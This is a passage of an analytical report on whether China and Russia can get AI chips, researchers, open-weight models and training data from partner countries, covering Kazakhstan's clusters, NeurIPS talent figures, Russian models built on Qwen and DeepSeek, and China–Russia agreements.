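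India is an unlikely source of compute for Chinese developers, even though both countries belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Their soldiers fought on the disputed border between them in 2020, and India has since banned TikTok and hundreds of other Chinese apps and kept Huawei out of its 5G networks. A Chinese company would probably find Indian regulators harder to deal with than Malaysian ones.

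### Iran, Belarus and North Korea

Moscow's closest political partners can supply the least. Iran has capable engineers and long experience of evading sanctions, but it has no legal access to advanced chips and was short of electricity even before the war. It has helped Russia much more with attack drones than it could with AI models.

Belarus has the most relevant industry of the three, though it does not bring Russia close to making a modern AI chip. The Belarusian company Planar helped develop Russia's 350-nanometre lithography machine, and Integral makes simple chips of the kind used in weapons and appliances. Belarus also has a sizeable software industry, although many programmers left after the government suppressed protests in 2020.

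North Korea has sent Russia soldiers and ammunition. It could also steal software or earn money, but it has no known AI cluster of any importance. According to the FBI, its hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Thousands of its IT workers also take jobs abroad under false identities.

### Why the hosts accept American terms

A government that wants a large AI data centre has few suppliers to buy the chips from. Huawei would have to supply about 225,000 Ascend 950DTs to replace the 45,000 chips that Firebird may bring to Kazakhstan. Those 950DTs would cost more than $8 billion at the recent price and amount to 70 per cent of the number Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026.

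Hosts still depend on the United States after the first delivery, because operators soon need newer chips. If a host serves a forbidden customer, the United States can punish it by refusing the next licence.

Kazakhstan shows how a government can stay on good terms with both sides under these conditions. It sends most of its oil exports through Russia and has chosen Rosatom to lead the construction of its first large nuclear power plant, so it can't safely turn Russian companies away. It can give them offices, customers and ordinary cloud services while reserving most of its Nvidia chips for others. Tokayev's promises in Moscow and the American licence for Ekibastuz are both consistent with this arrangement.

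The arrangement is less reliable for small clusters, which are easier to hide and may be legal. It also depends on how Washington handles licensing. If American licences became too slow or their conditions too strict, Kazakhstan or Saudi Arabia would have more reason to buy from Huawei, once Huawei has chips to spare. Beijing would set the conditions on those chips, and it has no reason to keep Chinese companies out.

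## Can partners replace lost scientific expertise?

China needs little outside help with AI research, because it trains most of its leading researchers itself. It needs more help with chip engineering, but the engineers with the needed expertise work for TSMC, Samsung and ASML, not for companies in countries friendly to Beijing. Russia has lost many specialists since 2022. China could teach Russia a lot, including how to run very large clusters of AI chips, but Russia has too few chips to use most of what it learned.

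### Where China's AI researchers train and work

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, offers the best regular measure of research talent. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference. They treat the country where a person earned their first degree as their country of origin.

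| NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Share working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Share working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Share of Chinese-origin authors working in China | 57% | 69% |

These percentages imply that about 4,200 of the sampled authors worked in China and that fewer than 300 of them had a first degree from another country. So China has built this workforce almost entirely from its own graduates, with no noticeable contribution from Russia or any other partner. It still loses far more people to the United States than it gains, with 30 Chinese-origin authors in the United States for every American-origin author in China, down from 46 in 2022.

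Few of the Chinese researchers already established in America have returned to China. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. But one of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, so even a few returns can matter a great deal.

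In June 2026 Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of Stanford University's Hoover Institution examined the careers of the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of those with international careers, 70 per cent had ended up in China. This does not contradict Sheehan and Zhuang's result, because they started with people who were in America, while most people who write papers for a Chinese company will naturally be in China. More usefully, the DeepSeek study found that 145 of the 271 researchers with known careers had never worked or studied outside China. The 80 who had spent time at American institutions were the most cited group, so American training still helped DeepSeek.

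Returns have also grown across science as a whole. A Stanford study found that 31 ethnically Chinese scientists moved back from abroad in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*.

### What Russia has lost since 2022

Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists had left the country that year. He said that about 80 per cent of them still worked for Russian companies from abroad, though as a minister he had reason to emphasise this. Most were ordinary programmers, and nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the AI researchers among them.

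Publication records show a wider decline. The monthly number of papers by Russian authors in journals covered by Web of Science, a citation index, fell from 6,265 in January 2022 to 3,282 two years later, according to Times Higher Education's *Is collaboration with Russia really declining?*. The analysis attributes the drop more to departmental cuts, repression and the departure of leading scientists than to the loss of foreign partners. About 40 per cent of Russian papers still had a foreign co-author, slightly less than before.

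Scholars who stayed in Russia have turned towards China, at least in applied fields. *Frontlines and faultlines* (2026) reports that China's share of Russian engineering collaborations rose from 1.4 per cent before 2014 to 12.9 per cent after 2022. In materials science it rose from 2.0 to 9.2 per cent, while Germany's fell from 18.6 to 10.5 per cent. Scholars who left Russia showed no such shift and kept working with Americans and Germans about as much as before, so Russia lost their Western contacts as well as their labour.

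China's rising share of Russia's international joint papers makes the new partnership look larger than it is. The number of papers with China stayed roughly constant while Russia's other collaborations shrank. Science|Business reported 3,538 Russian-Chinese papers across all fields in 2022 and 3,280 in 2023, and expected the 2023 figure to rise by a few hundred once the data were complete.

### How much do China and Russia publish together on AI?

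Chinese and Russian researchers wrote 296 English-language AI papers together between 2010 and 2019, according to a 2021 study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Chinese and American researchers wrote about 38,000 together, nearly 129 times as many. Russian researchers also wrote roughly two and a half times as many AI papers with Americans as with Chinese colleagues. The China–Russia papers made up about 2 per cent of Russia's AI output and less than 0.1 per cent of China's.

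Joint work was growing fast from this low base, with 14 times as many papers in 2019 as in 2010. CSET's count excludes papers in Russian and Chinese, and there seems to be no comparable AI count for the period after the invasion of Ukraine.

More recent figures cover a wider set of technologies. ASPI, an Australian think tank partly funded by the country's defence department, analysed more than 7 million papers in 74 fields. Large countries write more joint papers simply because they write more of everything, so ASPI adjusts for size:

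collaboration intensity = weighted joint papers ÷ √(country A's output × country B's output)

ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* ranks China's partners using a weighting that gives a paper less credit when its authors come from additional countries. Russia ranked only 22nd in 2024, two places behind Belarus. The United States was still China's largest partner by volume, although its share of China's international papers had fallen from nearly half in 2016 to just over a quarter.

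Chinese and American institutions still work together on leading AI research. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think* counted 141 papers with authors from both countries among 5,290 at NeurIPS 2025 (2.7 per cent), compared with 134 of 4,497 the year before (3.0 per cent). In machine learning more broadly, *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a fall in the share of international papers between 2020 and 2024 to fewer joint papers by Chinese and American researchers. China has therefore lost some, though far from all, of its Western collaboration in AI, and Russia has not replaced what it lost.

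### Joint universities and Huawei's Russian laboratories

China and Russia have built several institutions together. The best known is Shenzhen MSU-BIT University, founded in 2016 by Moscow State University, the Beijing Institute of Technology and Shenzhen's city government, according to the state newspaper China Daily. It mainly trains students, so its effect on research will take years to appear.

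In 2023 Xi'an Technological University set up a joint training programme with Peter the Great St Petersburg Polytechnic University (SPbPU), according to ASPI findings reported in RFE/RL's *China's Defense Universities Help Russia Offset Sanctions And Export Controls*. Xi'an Technological University works with Chinese weapons companies, and SPbPU has close ties to the arms industry. The programme has since grown, and in April 2026 the universities signed an agreement on master's and doctoral courses, according to SPbPU's *Visit of the Polytechnic delegation to Xi'an, China* (2026). They have also discussed SPbPU's hopes for joint research on AI, new materials and energy.

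The Xi'an programme is part of a wider pattern. ASPI reported in preliminary findings from 2025 that all 68 Chinese universities with official defence links had deepened their research ties with Russia since 2019. The growth was concentrated in aeronautics and drones. Russia still leads China in some aircraft engines, which gives both sides something to trade, but it has much less to offer in AI.

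Some of the newer projects concern AI. The Moscow research university Skoltech has opened a laboratory for industrial AI with Qingdao University of Science and Technology, and Shenzhen University has proposed another to Novosibirsk State University (NSU). The NSU team's software is meant for construction, energy and city management, according to the university's *Shenzhen University Proposes Joint AI Laboratory with NSU*. Such work could be useful to the partners without bringing either closer to a frontier model.

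Western knowledge might also reach Russia through universities in China. ASPI examined Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University, a British-Chinese campus near Shanghai with about 25,000 students. The university has a school of chip engineering and opened a centre for cooperation with Russia in November 2024. The centre's Chinese co-director also runs the campus's technology transfer company. ASPI sees a risk that British-supported research could end up in Russia, but gives no example of this. The University of Liverpool says it has no involvement in the centre.

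Huawei's laboratories in Russia are probably a more important channel, and they bring Russian expertise to China. The company has employed Russian mathematicians and programmers since the late 1990s, in Moscow, St Petersburg, Novosibirsk and other cities. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, often credits a young Russian mathematician with a breakthrough in its mobile network software. In 2020 Ren said that Huawei had moved research money from the United States to Russia after Washington blacklisted the company, and had hired more Russian scientists and raised their pay.

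Huawei's AI laboratory, Noah's Ark, has had a team in Moscow working on language models, including ways to recognise machine-written text. Strong mathematicians can help Huawei make training software more efficient or compress a model so that it runs on fewer chips. But Huawei reportedly moved some of its Russian staff to Central Asia in 2022, and it is unclear how many people its Russian laboratories now employ. Russia gets salaries and experience from these laboratories, while Huawei owns most of the results.

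### Recruiting chip engineers from Western suppliers

Chipmaking depends on knowledge that engineers gain on the job, such as how to adjust an etching machine when too many dies fail. China has obtained much of this knowledge by hiring people from TSMC, Samsung and ASML, and the companies' home governments are trying to stop this hiring.

The most successful recruit is probably Liang Mong-song, a Taiwanese engineer who worked at TSMC and Samsung before becoming joint chief executive of SMIC in 2017. SMIC later made 7-nanometre chips without EUV machines. In March 2025 Taiwanese investigators said they were looking into 11 Chinese companies suspected of illegally poaching engineers, and accused SMIC of using a company registered in Samoa to hide a recruiting operation in Taiwan.

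South Korean prosecutors charged ten people in December 2025 over the alleged transfer of Samsung's memory technology to CXMT. They said one former Samsung researcher had copied out hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand. The case suggests that the missing knowledge is very detailed and that one employee can take a lot of it with them.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers helped build China's EUV prototype. Some received signing bonuses of roughly $420,000 to $700,000 and worked under false names. ASML relies on specialised suppliers for the mirrors and other parts, so its former staff know only some of what a complete machine requires.

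The United States restricted this channel in October 2022, when it barred American citizens and residents from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. Engineers had to choose between their jobs in China and their American citizenship or residency, and many left those jobs. Taiwan and South Korea have also introduced heavier penalties for leaking chip technology.

No country politically close to China has engineers with comparable experience. India has many chip designers, but a lot of them work for American companies, and design is the part of chipmaking where China needs the least help. Engineers in Belarus and Russia know how to build much older equipment.

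Russia has tried to obtain Western knowledge in the same way, with less success. In July 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked at ASML and the chipmaker NXP to three years in prison for passing sensitive information to Russia. Manuals from a modern fab are of limited use to Russia's chip industry because its own lithography machine makes 350-nanometre chips.

### Who knows how to run a very large cluster?

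Running a very large cluster is a separate skill from designing a model. The hardest part is coping with breakdowns. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Engineers have to save the model's state often, find the broken part quickly and restart thousands of chips together.

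China has engineers who can train models on moderately large clusters. In 2024, ByteDance described training a model on 12,288 Nvidia chips at 55 per cent of their peak speed, which is a very good result. American restrictions on rented chips may now deprive Chinese engineers of practice on bigger clusters. They can get some practice at Huawei's sites, but Huawei's Ascend chips fail in different ways from Nvidia's and run different software. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Ascend chips shows that experience with one kind of chip does not transfer easily to the other.

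Russian engineers have had far less practice handling failures in large training runs. Yandex trained a 100-billion-parameter language model on 800 A100s in 65 days and released it in 2022. At Meta's failure rate, a cluster of that size would fail only once every two and a half days.

Some of Yandex's best infrastructure engineers now work for its former parent company, Nebius, which is based in Amsterdam. When the company sold Yandex's Russian business in 2024, it kept about 1,300 employees, took its current name and began renting out AI chips. In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to buy $17.4 billion of computing capacity from it. Russia will find it hard to win these engineers back while it has no clusters of that size for them to run.

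Chinese companies could teach Russian engineers to operate larger systems, especially if Huawei sold Russia the hardware and sent staff to install it. Russian-speaking engineers could also gain some experience on Kazakhstan's new clusters, though probably while working for American or Kazakh employers.

### The NeurIPS dispute

On 23 March 2026 NeurIPS published rules for that year's conference that barred submissions from organisations under US sanctions. The rules linked to a search tool covering all the US Treasury's sanctions lists. One of these lists, which includes Huawei and SMIC, only restricts investment, so the rules seemed to exclude two companies with which American researchers could still legally exchange papers.

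On 25 March the China Computer Federation called for a boycott of the conference, and two named Tencent researchers had declined senior roles there, according to Caixin Global (2026). Two days later the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a large body close to the government, stopped paying for scholars to attend. Papers at the conference would also no longer count as representative achievements in applications for CAST funding, according to its *Statement* (2026). CAST accused the organisers of "injecting political hegemony into academic exchange", as The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) reports.

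The organisers backed down the same day. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a misunderstanding between its foundation and its lawyers, apologised and replaced the link. Some researchers outside China had also objected. A computer scientist in Singapore had refused to review papers, and others wanted the foundation to move out of American jurisdiction, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

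Chinese researchers had a lot of bargaining power because 41 per cent of the authors sampled at the previous conference worked in China. The final list of organisers includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. However, CAST does not appear to have withdrawn its measures. It said it would direct the money to Chinese conferences and to foreign ones that respect Chinese scholars.

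Russians gained much less from the correction. The foundation must still obey the stricter American sanctions, which cover Sberbank and Skoltech. Researchers at both institutions therefore still seem to be shut out, although they can read the papers online.

### Is published research enough?

Anyone can read most AI research without joining a partnership. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017. Sberbank's GigaChat 3 Ultra, released in November 2025, uses a memory-saving method that DeepSeek described in a 2024 paper. Sberbank didn't need an agreement with DeepSeek to use it. Developers can also learn from open-weight models, which they can inspect and reuse.

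American companies no longer publish much of what they know about building frontier models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, the hardware, the training data and the training method. Companies also rarely describe failed experiments, and knowing about those could save a competitor a lot of compute.

This secrecy gives China little extra reason to seek partnerships, because Russia, Iran and Kazakhstan don't know what OpenAI left out either. Chinese developers can learn some of it by hiring people from American laboratories and work out more through their own experiments. They have plenty of researchers to run those experiments but not enough chips.

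Russia is in a different position because Chinese companies have unpublished experience that it lacks. A few engineers from ByteDance or DeepSeek could probably save Sberbank months of work on its next model. But those companies have little commercial reason to send them, and would risk American sanctions by helping a blacklisted bank.

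## Can shared models and data make up for missing chips?

Downloading a finished model saves most of the compute needed to build one, which helps Russia far more than China. T-Bank, a large Russian bank, turned Alibaba's Qwen3-32B into a strong Russian-language model with about a 900th of the compute Alibaba used for its main training run. But the bank still needs chips to serve users or train a successor. Data from friendly countries is less useful for frontier models, although it can help with narrower systems such as facial recognition and drones.

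### What an open-weight model hands over

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose trained parameters other people can download, run and adapt. They get the result of the training run, usually without the training data or any record of failed experiments. The original developer can't switch off the copies or see what people ask them, so if a Russian company runs Qwen on its own machines, Alibaba can't see the conversations.

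A common rule of thumb gives the compute needed for training:

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × number of training tokens

Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, according to the technical report quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*. T-Bank then trained the 32-billion-parameter version on another 40 billion tokens, as its Gen-T team reports in *T-pro 2.0* (2025). The times below assume the chips reach 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed.

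| Training | Tokens | Calculations | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's main run for Qwen3-32B | 36 trillion | 6.9 × 10^24 | 35 years |
| T-Bank's further training | 40 billion | 7.7 × 10^21 | 2 weeks |

T-Bank's total computation was somewhat higher. It used a larger Qwen model to rewrite the answers in its training text, which would have added at most about a quarter to the computation, and later tuned its model on about 500,000 examples. Alibaba's training run would still be hundreds of times as large.

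T-Bank also reduced the computing needed to run the model in Russian. Qwen3's vocabulary split Russian words into too many tokens, so the bank replaced 34,000 rarely used entries with Cyrillic ones. Across eight languages written in Cyrillic, the average fell from 3.63 tokens per word to 2.71, or about a quarter fewer tokens for the same text.

T-Bank's tests show that it made Alibaba's Qwen3-32B better at Russian, but most of the model's reasoning ability came from Alibaba. T-Bank's version scored 0.66 on MERA, a set of Russian-language tests, up from 0.582 for the original. Its score on Russian olympiad mathematics rose only from 0.529 to 0.541, and its score on hard science questions fell slightly.

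On the same mathematics test, Sberbank's GigaChat 2 Max scored 0.142 and YandexGPT 5 Pro scored 0.130. The comparison probably favors T-Bank's model because it can reason step by step before it answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which doesn't, scored only 0.106.

### Which Russian models build on Chinese ones?

Russia's largest AI developers have trained models from scratch, while T-Bank and some smaller groups build on Qwen.

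| Model | Developer | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3 | Sberbank | From scratch, with a design inspired by DeepSeek V3 |
| GigaChat 4 | Sberbank | Apparently from scratch, with some DeepSeek methods |
| YandexGPT 5 Lite | Yandex | From scratch |
| Alice AI LLM (2025) | Yandex | Another developer's open weights, source unnamed |
| Alice AI, 80 billion parameters (2026) | Yandex | From scratch |
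| T-pro 1.0 and 2.0 | T-Bank | Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3 |
| Borealis | VikhrModels | A small Qwen model and OpenAI's Whisper |

Sberbank released GigaChat 4 in November 2026 after training it on about 20 trillion tokens, according to Antipov (2026), in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*. Like DeepSeek V3, the model sends each token through 8 of 256 "experts", or specialised groups of parameters, plus one shared expert. It also uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention to handle long documents, although Sberbank calls the architecture "proprietary" in a press release on ITWeb, *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026). Sberbank has published the base model and intermediate versions from training, which should help outsiders check the model's origins.

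By the rule of thumb, training GigaChat 4 took about 4.9 × 10^24 calculations, a twentieth as many as a recent frontier run. That run alone would have taken about 19 months on the A100s of Sberbank's Christofari Neo. The bank probably used newer chips. According to its model card, an earlier version, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, was trained entirely in an 8-bit floating-point format that the A100 doesn't support. Nvidia introduced that format with the H100, which reached customers after the company had stopped shipping to Russia. Sberbank most likely bought such chips through intermediaries or used them abroad.

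GigaChat has improved quickly. In June 2025, *Import AI 417* (Clark, 2025) described the open GigaChat models as significantly poorer than Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. In Sberbank's own tests, GigaChat 4 scored 71.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which measures how well a model completes jobs by typing commands into a computer. That put it ahead of DeepSeek 4.1, at 61.8, but behind the French Mistral 4 Large, at 77.8. On the academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam, GigaChat 4 scored 23.9 per cent, well below DeepSeek's 43.4.

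These scores depend heavily on how the developer runs the test. The GigaChat 3.5 model card gives a score of 42.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults. Sberbank's later report on GigaChat 4 gives GigaChat 3.5 a score of 64.7 per cent on the same test. The apparent progress between the two generations could therefore shrink or grow under another testing method.

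Yandex has used both approaches. It trained YandexGPT 5 Lite on 15 trillion tokens, according to *Digest of models based on YandexGPT 5 Lite*. For Alice AI LLM, a much larger model introduced in October 2025, it further trained someone else's open weights on its own data, according to *Alice AI Models by Yandex* in the third-party directory LLM Reference. The directory doesn't name the original model, so it may not have been Chinese.

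In September 2026 Yandex released a language model that it had trained from scratch, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» выложил в открытый доступ Alice AI Search Pretrain* (2026). *Яндекс открыл 80-миллиардную языковую модель, обученную с нуля* (Darth Sahara, 2026) also describes an 80-billion-parameter Yandex model that did not start from anyone else's weights.

T-Bank built its first large model, *T-pro-it-1.0*, by training Qwen 2.5 on another 140 billion tokens. Russia's AI Alliance, an industry group that includes Sberbank, Yandex and T-Bank, counts the bank's newer T-Pro 2.1 as part of the country's "sovereign" AI. That model is the same size as T-pro 2.0 and probably has the same Qwen base. *Borealis* (Ilya, Ksenia and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller project that joins a Qwen language model to Whisper, OpenAI's open speech-recognition model.

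Respublica, a Lithuanian outlet, reports that most Russian developers rely on Qwen or DeepSeek because sanctions have made training from scratch uneconomic. That may be true of smaller developers, but it doesn't describe the latest models from Sberbank or Yandex.

Russian businesses also use Chinese models directly. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that Qwen processed 21.2 per cent of tokens on Yandex's AI platform in the first half of 2026, DeepSeek 13.5 per cent and Yandex's own models 54 per cent. The platform's use of Chinese models had grown more than fivefold from the previous year. These figures cover one platform and exclude models that companies download and run themselves.

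Western open models reach Russia the same way. OpenAI's GPT-OSS accounted for another 7.5 per cent of the platform's tokens, and Yandex Cloud's *Yandex AI Studio* also lists Google's Gemma. Developers in other countries build on Chinese models too. Researchers in the United Arab Emirates based the K2 Think reasoning model on Qwen 2.5, and Singapore's national AI programme has adapted Qwen3 for Southeast Asian languages.

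China gains much less from other countries' open models because its own are already among the best. Chinese developers can download GigaChat 4, but it uses many DeepSeek methods they already know.

### What the recipient still lacks

A company with an open-weight model still needs chips to answer its users. T-Bank's demonstration service ran its model on one H100 and supported about 20 people at a time. At that rate, 100,000 simultaneous users would need 5,000 H100s, which together have more than three times the computing power of Russia's best-known pre-war machines. A commercial service could serve more users per chip if it accepted slower answers. Larger models need more chips even for one user, and Sberbank's suggested set-up for GigaChat 4 uses 16 H100s.

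Gomes points out that running a foreign model cheaply doesn't give a country the capacity to train one. A Russian developer can study Qwen's parameters, use the model to write training examples and skip much of the work of catching up. But the developer would need its own experiments and a much larger training run to surpass Qwen. Better methods could reduce the compute required, but Chinese and American developers can use them too.

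Chinese companies could also stop publishing their best models. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. An expert quoted by the AI Alliance doubts that Russia will completely lose access to Chinese AI, but thinks access "may simply become more regulated". If releases stopped, Russian companies could keep using their existing copies, but these would gradually fall behind newer models.

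American restrictions on China can also weaken this channel. If Moonshot has to wait a year between major models because it can't rent enough chips, everyone who builds on its models has to wait too. American companies and officials also accuse Chinese laboratories of training on the outputs of US models, and the companies are trying to block this.

### Text in more languages

Extra data can't simply replace chips, because a developer needs compute to train on it. Adding 1 trillion tokens to GigaChat 4's 20 trillion would require about 5 per cent more compute. A developer with no spare chips would have to leave out other text or make the model smaller. New data helps such a developer only if the model learns more from it than from the text it replaces.

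Chinese developers already have plenty of foreign-language text. The training data for Alibaba's Qwen3 covers 119 languages and dialects, while Sberbank's model card *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* lists only 10 languages for the main GigaChat 3 collection. Russian makes up about 6 per cent of Common Crawl, a web archive that anyone can download for free, so Alibaba can get Russian text without an agreement with Moscow.

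T-Bank has published T-Wix, a Russian dataset of about 500,000 examples that Chinese developers could use. Much of it would be familiar to them, because the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek generated many of the answers. T-Wix is an example of Russian data becoming available to China, but there is no evidence that a Chinese laboratory has trained a frontier model on it.

A partner government could offer more in languages with little text online. Digitised archives, broadcasts and schoolbooks might greatly improve a model's Kazakh or Amharic, for example, but probably wouldn't improve its programming or mathematics much.

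### Surveillance and city data

Chinese companies have sold cameras, facial recognition and police control rooms to many governments. Researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank, counted 73 Huawei "safe city" agreements in 52 countries by 2019. A sale doesn't mean the footage goes to China, since the police may keep it on local servers.

The best-known planned transfer of data involves Zimbabwe. In 2018 the Chinese company CloudWalk agreed to build a facial recognition system there, and press reports said the company would receive images of Zimbabweans to make its software more accurate on darker skin. It is unclear how many images, if any, CloudWalk received.

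Le Monde reported in 2018 that computers at the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China denied it. If the report was right, the transfer was espionage. Nothing suggests that anyone used the data to train AI.

Such data can improve specialised products. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that Chinese facial recognition companies whose government contracts gave them access to more surveillance data later produced more commercial software. The study used data from inside China, but images of foreign faces could help a company in a similar way if its existing collection lacked them.

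The volume of surveillance video is a poor guide to its value for training a general model. If a city has 10,000 cameras that each produce 2 megabits a second, they generate about 216 terabytes a day. In seven hours, they produce as much data as the 15 trillion tokens of text in a large training set. Most of the footage would show the same streets, with no explanation of what people were doing or why. Developers of video models might use some of it, but they can also train on public films and online clips, which are more varied.

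### Industrial and scientific data

China needs less industrial data from other countries because it accounts for nearly 30 per cent of the world's manufacturing output. Its companies can collect machine readings, repair records and images of faulty products at home. Russia could add data from industries in which it has unusual experience, such as nuclear power, Arctic gas and some aircraft engines. These records would help a model predict when a turbine will fail, but few would help a general chatbot.

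Wishnick writes in *Russia and China's Grand Strategy* that the two countries have agreed to build three ground stations on each other's territory for their satellite navigation systems. Measurements from these stations make positioning more accurate, which could help guide vehicles and drones. Wishnick describes the two systems as complementary rather than interoperable.

The evidence of transfer is better in genetics. Reuters reported in 2021 that the Chinese company BGI had sold a prenatal test in at least 52 countries and used leftover samples and genetic data for research. Some data from women outside China was in a government-funded gene bank in Shenzhen. BGI said it had the women's consent and followed privacy law.

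Data like this can be decisive for a biological model. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on about 170,000 known structures. Laboratories had spent decades determining them, and web text could not have replaced them. But the structures were in a public archive, so DeepMind didn't need a government partnership to use them.

### Battlefield data

Russia has recent experience of a large war fought with drones, while China has not fought a war since 1979. Useful data from the war in Ukraine could include video of vehicles under camouflage, recordings of radio jamming and records of which attacks failed. A Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected about 2 million hours of drone video by late 2024. No comparable figure is public for Russia, though its forces have probably recorded a great deal.

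There is more evidence of China and Russia sharing equipment and training than datasets. According to documents from 2023 and 2024 that Wishnick cites, Russian forces test Chinese drone technology in Ukraine. Wishnick also cites reports that Russia has trained Chinese troops in drone warfare and urban combat since 2024, and that China secretly trained about 200 Russian soldiers in drone warfare and mine clearance. No public document seems to show Russia giving China a large collection of labelled battlefield video.

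Some data probably reaches China through the tests, because a manufacturer would want to know why its drone lost contact or missed. The data could improve the next drone even if Russia never shared its wider archive. But both governments have reasons to withhold information that could reveal weaknesses in their equipment.

Battlefield data could make up for missing chips in military target recognition. A system that recognises tanks in drone video is much smaller than a frontier language model, and a developer can train it on a few chips. Good footage of hidden tanks may be harder to get than compute. The same footage would do little to help a model write software or prove theorems.

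### Is partner data a decisive advantage?

The idea that access to data could decide the AI race became popular before today's language models. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee compared China's position in data to Saudi Arabia's in oil. Much commercial AI at the time recognised faces, recommended products or assessed borrowers, and companies with more users could often do these tasks better. By the same reasoning, countries that buy Chinese systems would widen China's lead by supplying data on people and situations that its own data lacks.

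Critics of this view argue that partner data matters less at the frontier, where developers rely on public text, synthetic data and training environments. Synthetic data is text that models produce for training, such as a mathematics problem with a worked solution. Sberbank's training data for GigaChat 3.1 included about 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens, around 140 times as many tokens as T-Bank used to train Qwen further.

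A training environment gives a model a task and automatically checks the result. For example, the task might be to repair a program, and the environment would run the program's tests and reward the changes that pass. Developers can build many such tasks from public code, and the model can attempt each one thousands of times.

Both methods use a lot of compute. A model needs about two calculations per active parameter to produce a token. If a model with GigaChat 3.1's 36 billion active parameters wrote all 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens, it would need about 4 × 10^23 calculations. That is roughly a sixth of the compute needed to train the same model on 11 trillion tokens, and chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train a model. So a developer short of chips will also find it harder to produce good synthetic data.

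The critics' argument is stronger for general frontier models. DeepSeek and Alibaba built theirs without any known large supply of data from partner governments, and no public evidence shows that such data greatly improved any Chinese frontier model. Lee's argument still applies where the data is rare and the model can be small, as in drone targeting and some areas of medicine. It could become more important for robots, which need examples of physical work that the web doesn't contain, but China can collect many of those in its own factories.

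## Do China–Russia agreements, BRICS and other bodies move real resources?

There is no public record of BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) or any newer body led by China or Russia delivering AI chips or a large amount of compute to a member. The most specific promise so far is China's offer of 5,000 training places. Most other commitments are declarations or plans to share experience. Common standards, payment channels and votes at the United Nations could still matter later.

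### The expert council and the leaders' statements

The Russian–Chinese expert council on AI first met on 19 and 20 September 2026 in Irkutsk, Siberia. Sberbank proposed the council, and two Russian ministries supported it. Officials from both governments attended, along with technology companies and research centres, according to the regional news agency SIA's *Первое заседание Российско-китайского экспертного совета по искусственному интеллекту* (2026). The agency describes the council as the main working body for "synchronising" the two countries' technology stacks, meaning the hardware, software and models that make up an AI system.

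The agenda covered research and business links, common technical standards and joint approaches to developing AI. Sberbank's Andrey Neznamov said he hoped the council would lead to real joint projects with Chinese companies and AI laboratories. Yao Jia, a Chinese industry ministry official, said the main achievement was the move "from declarations to a practical platform". But the only results SIA reports are an invitation to Sberbank's November conference in Moscow and a joint team to prepare for a programming olympiad.

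A first meeting rarely produces contracts, and the companies may have discussed more in private. But Sberbank had been seeking Chinese chips since at least May, and those talks were reportedly still inconclusive in November.

Prime ministers Li Qiang and Mikhail Mishustin met in St Petersburg on 21 October. In a joint communiqué, the two governments agreed to follow AI's development together and share experience of regulating it, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026), the Russian parliament's newspaper. They also affirmed each country's right to regulate AI under its own laws. China Daily's *China, Russia eye ties in AI, other frontier sectors* (2026) reports that they want AI to become a new driver of cooperation. Neither account mentions a promise of chips, computing time or money for AI. In September, Vladimir Putin had welcomed China's initiative to unite international efforts on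 AI in similarly general terms, RIA Novosti (2026) reported.

Some military plans seem more specific. The USCC cites leaked documents in which China proposes that the two countries develop swarms of autonomous attack drones, combining Russian battlefield knowledge with Chinese AI and manufacturing. This is also only a proposal, but both governments would have good reason to keep any deliveries secret.

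### BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation

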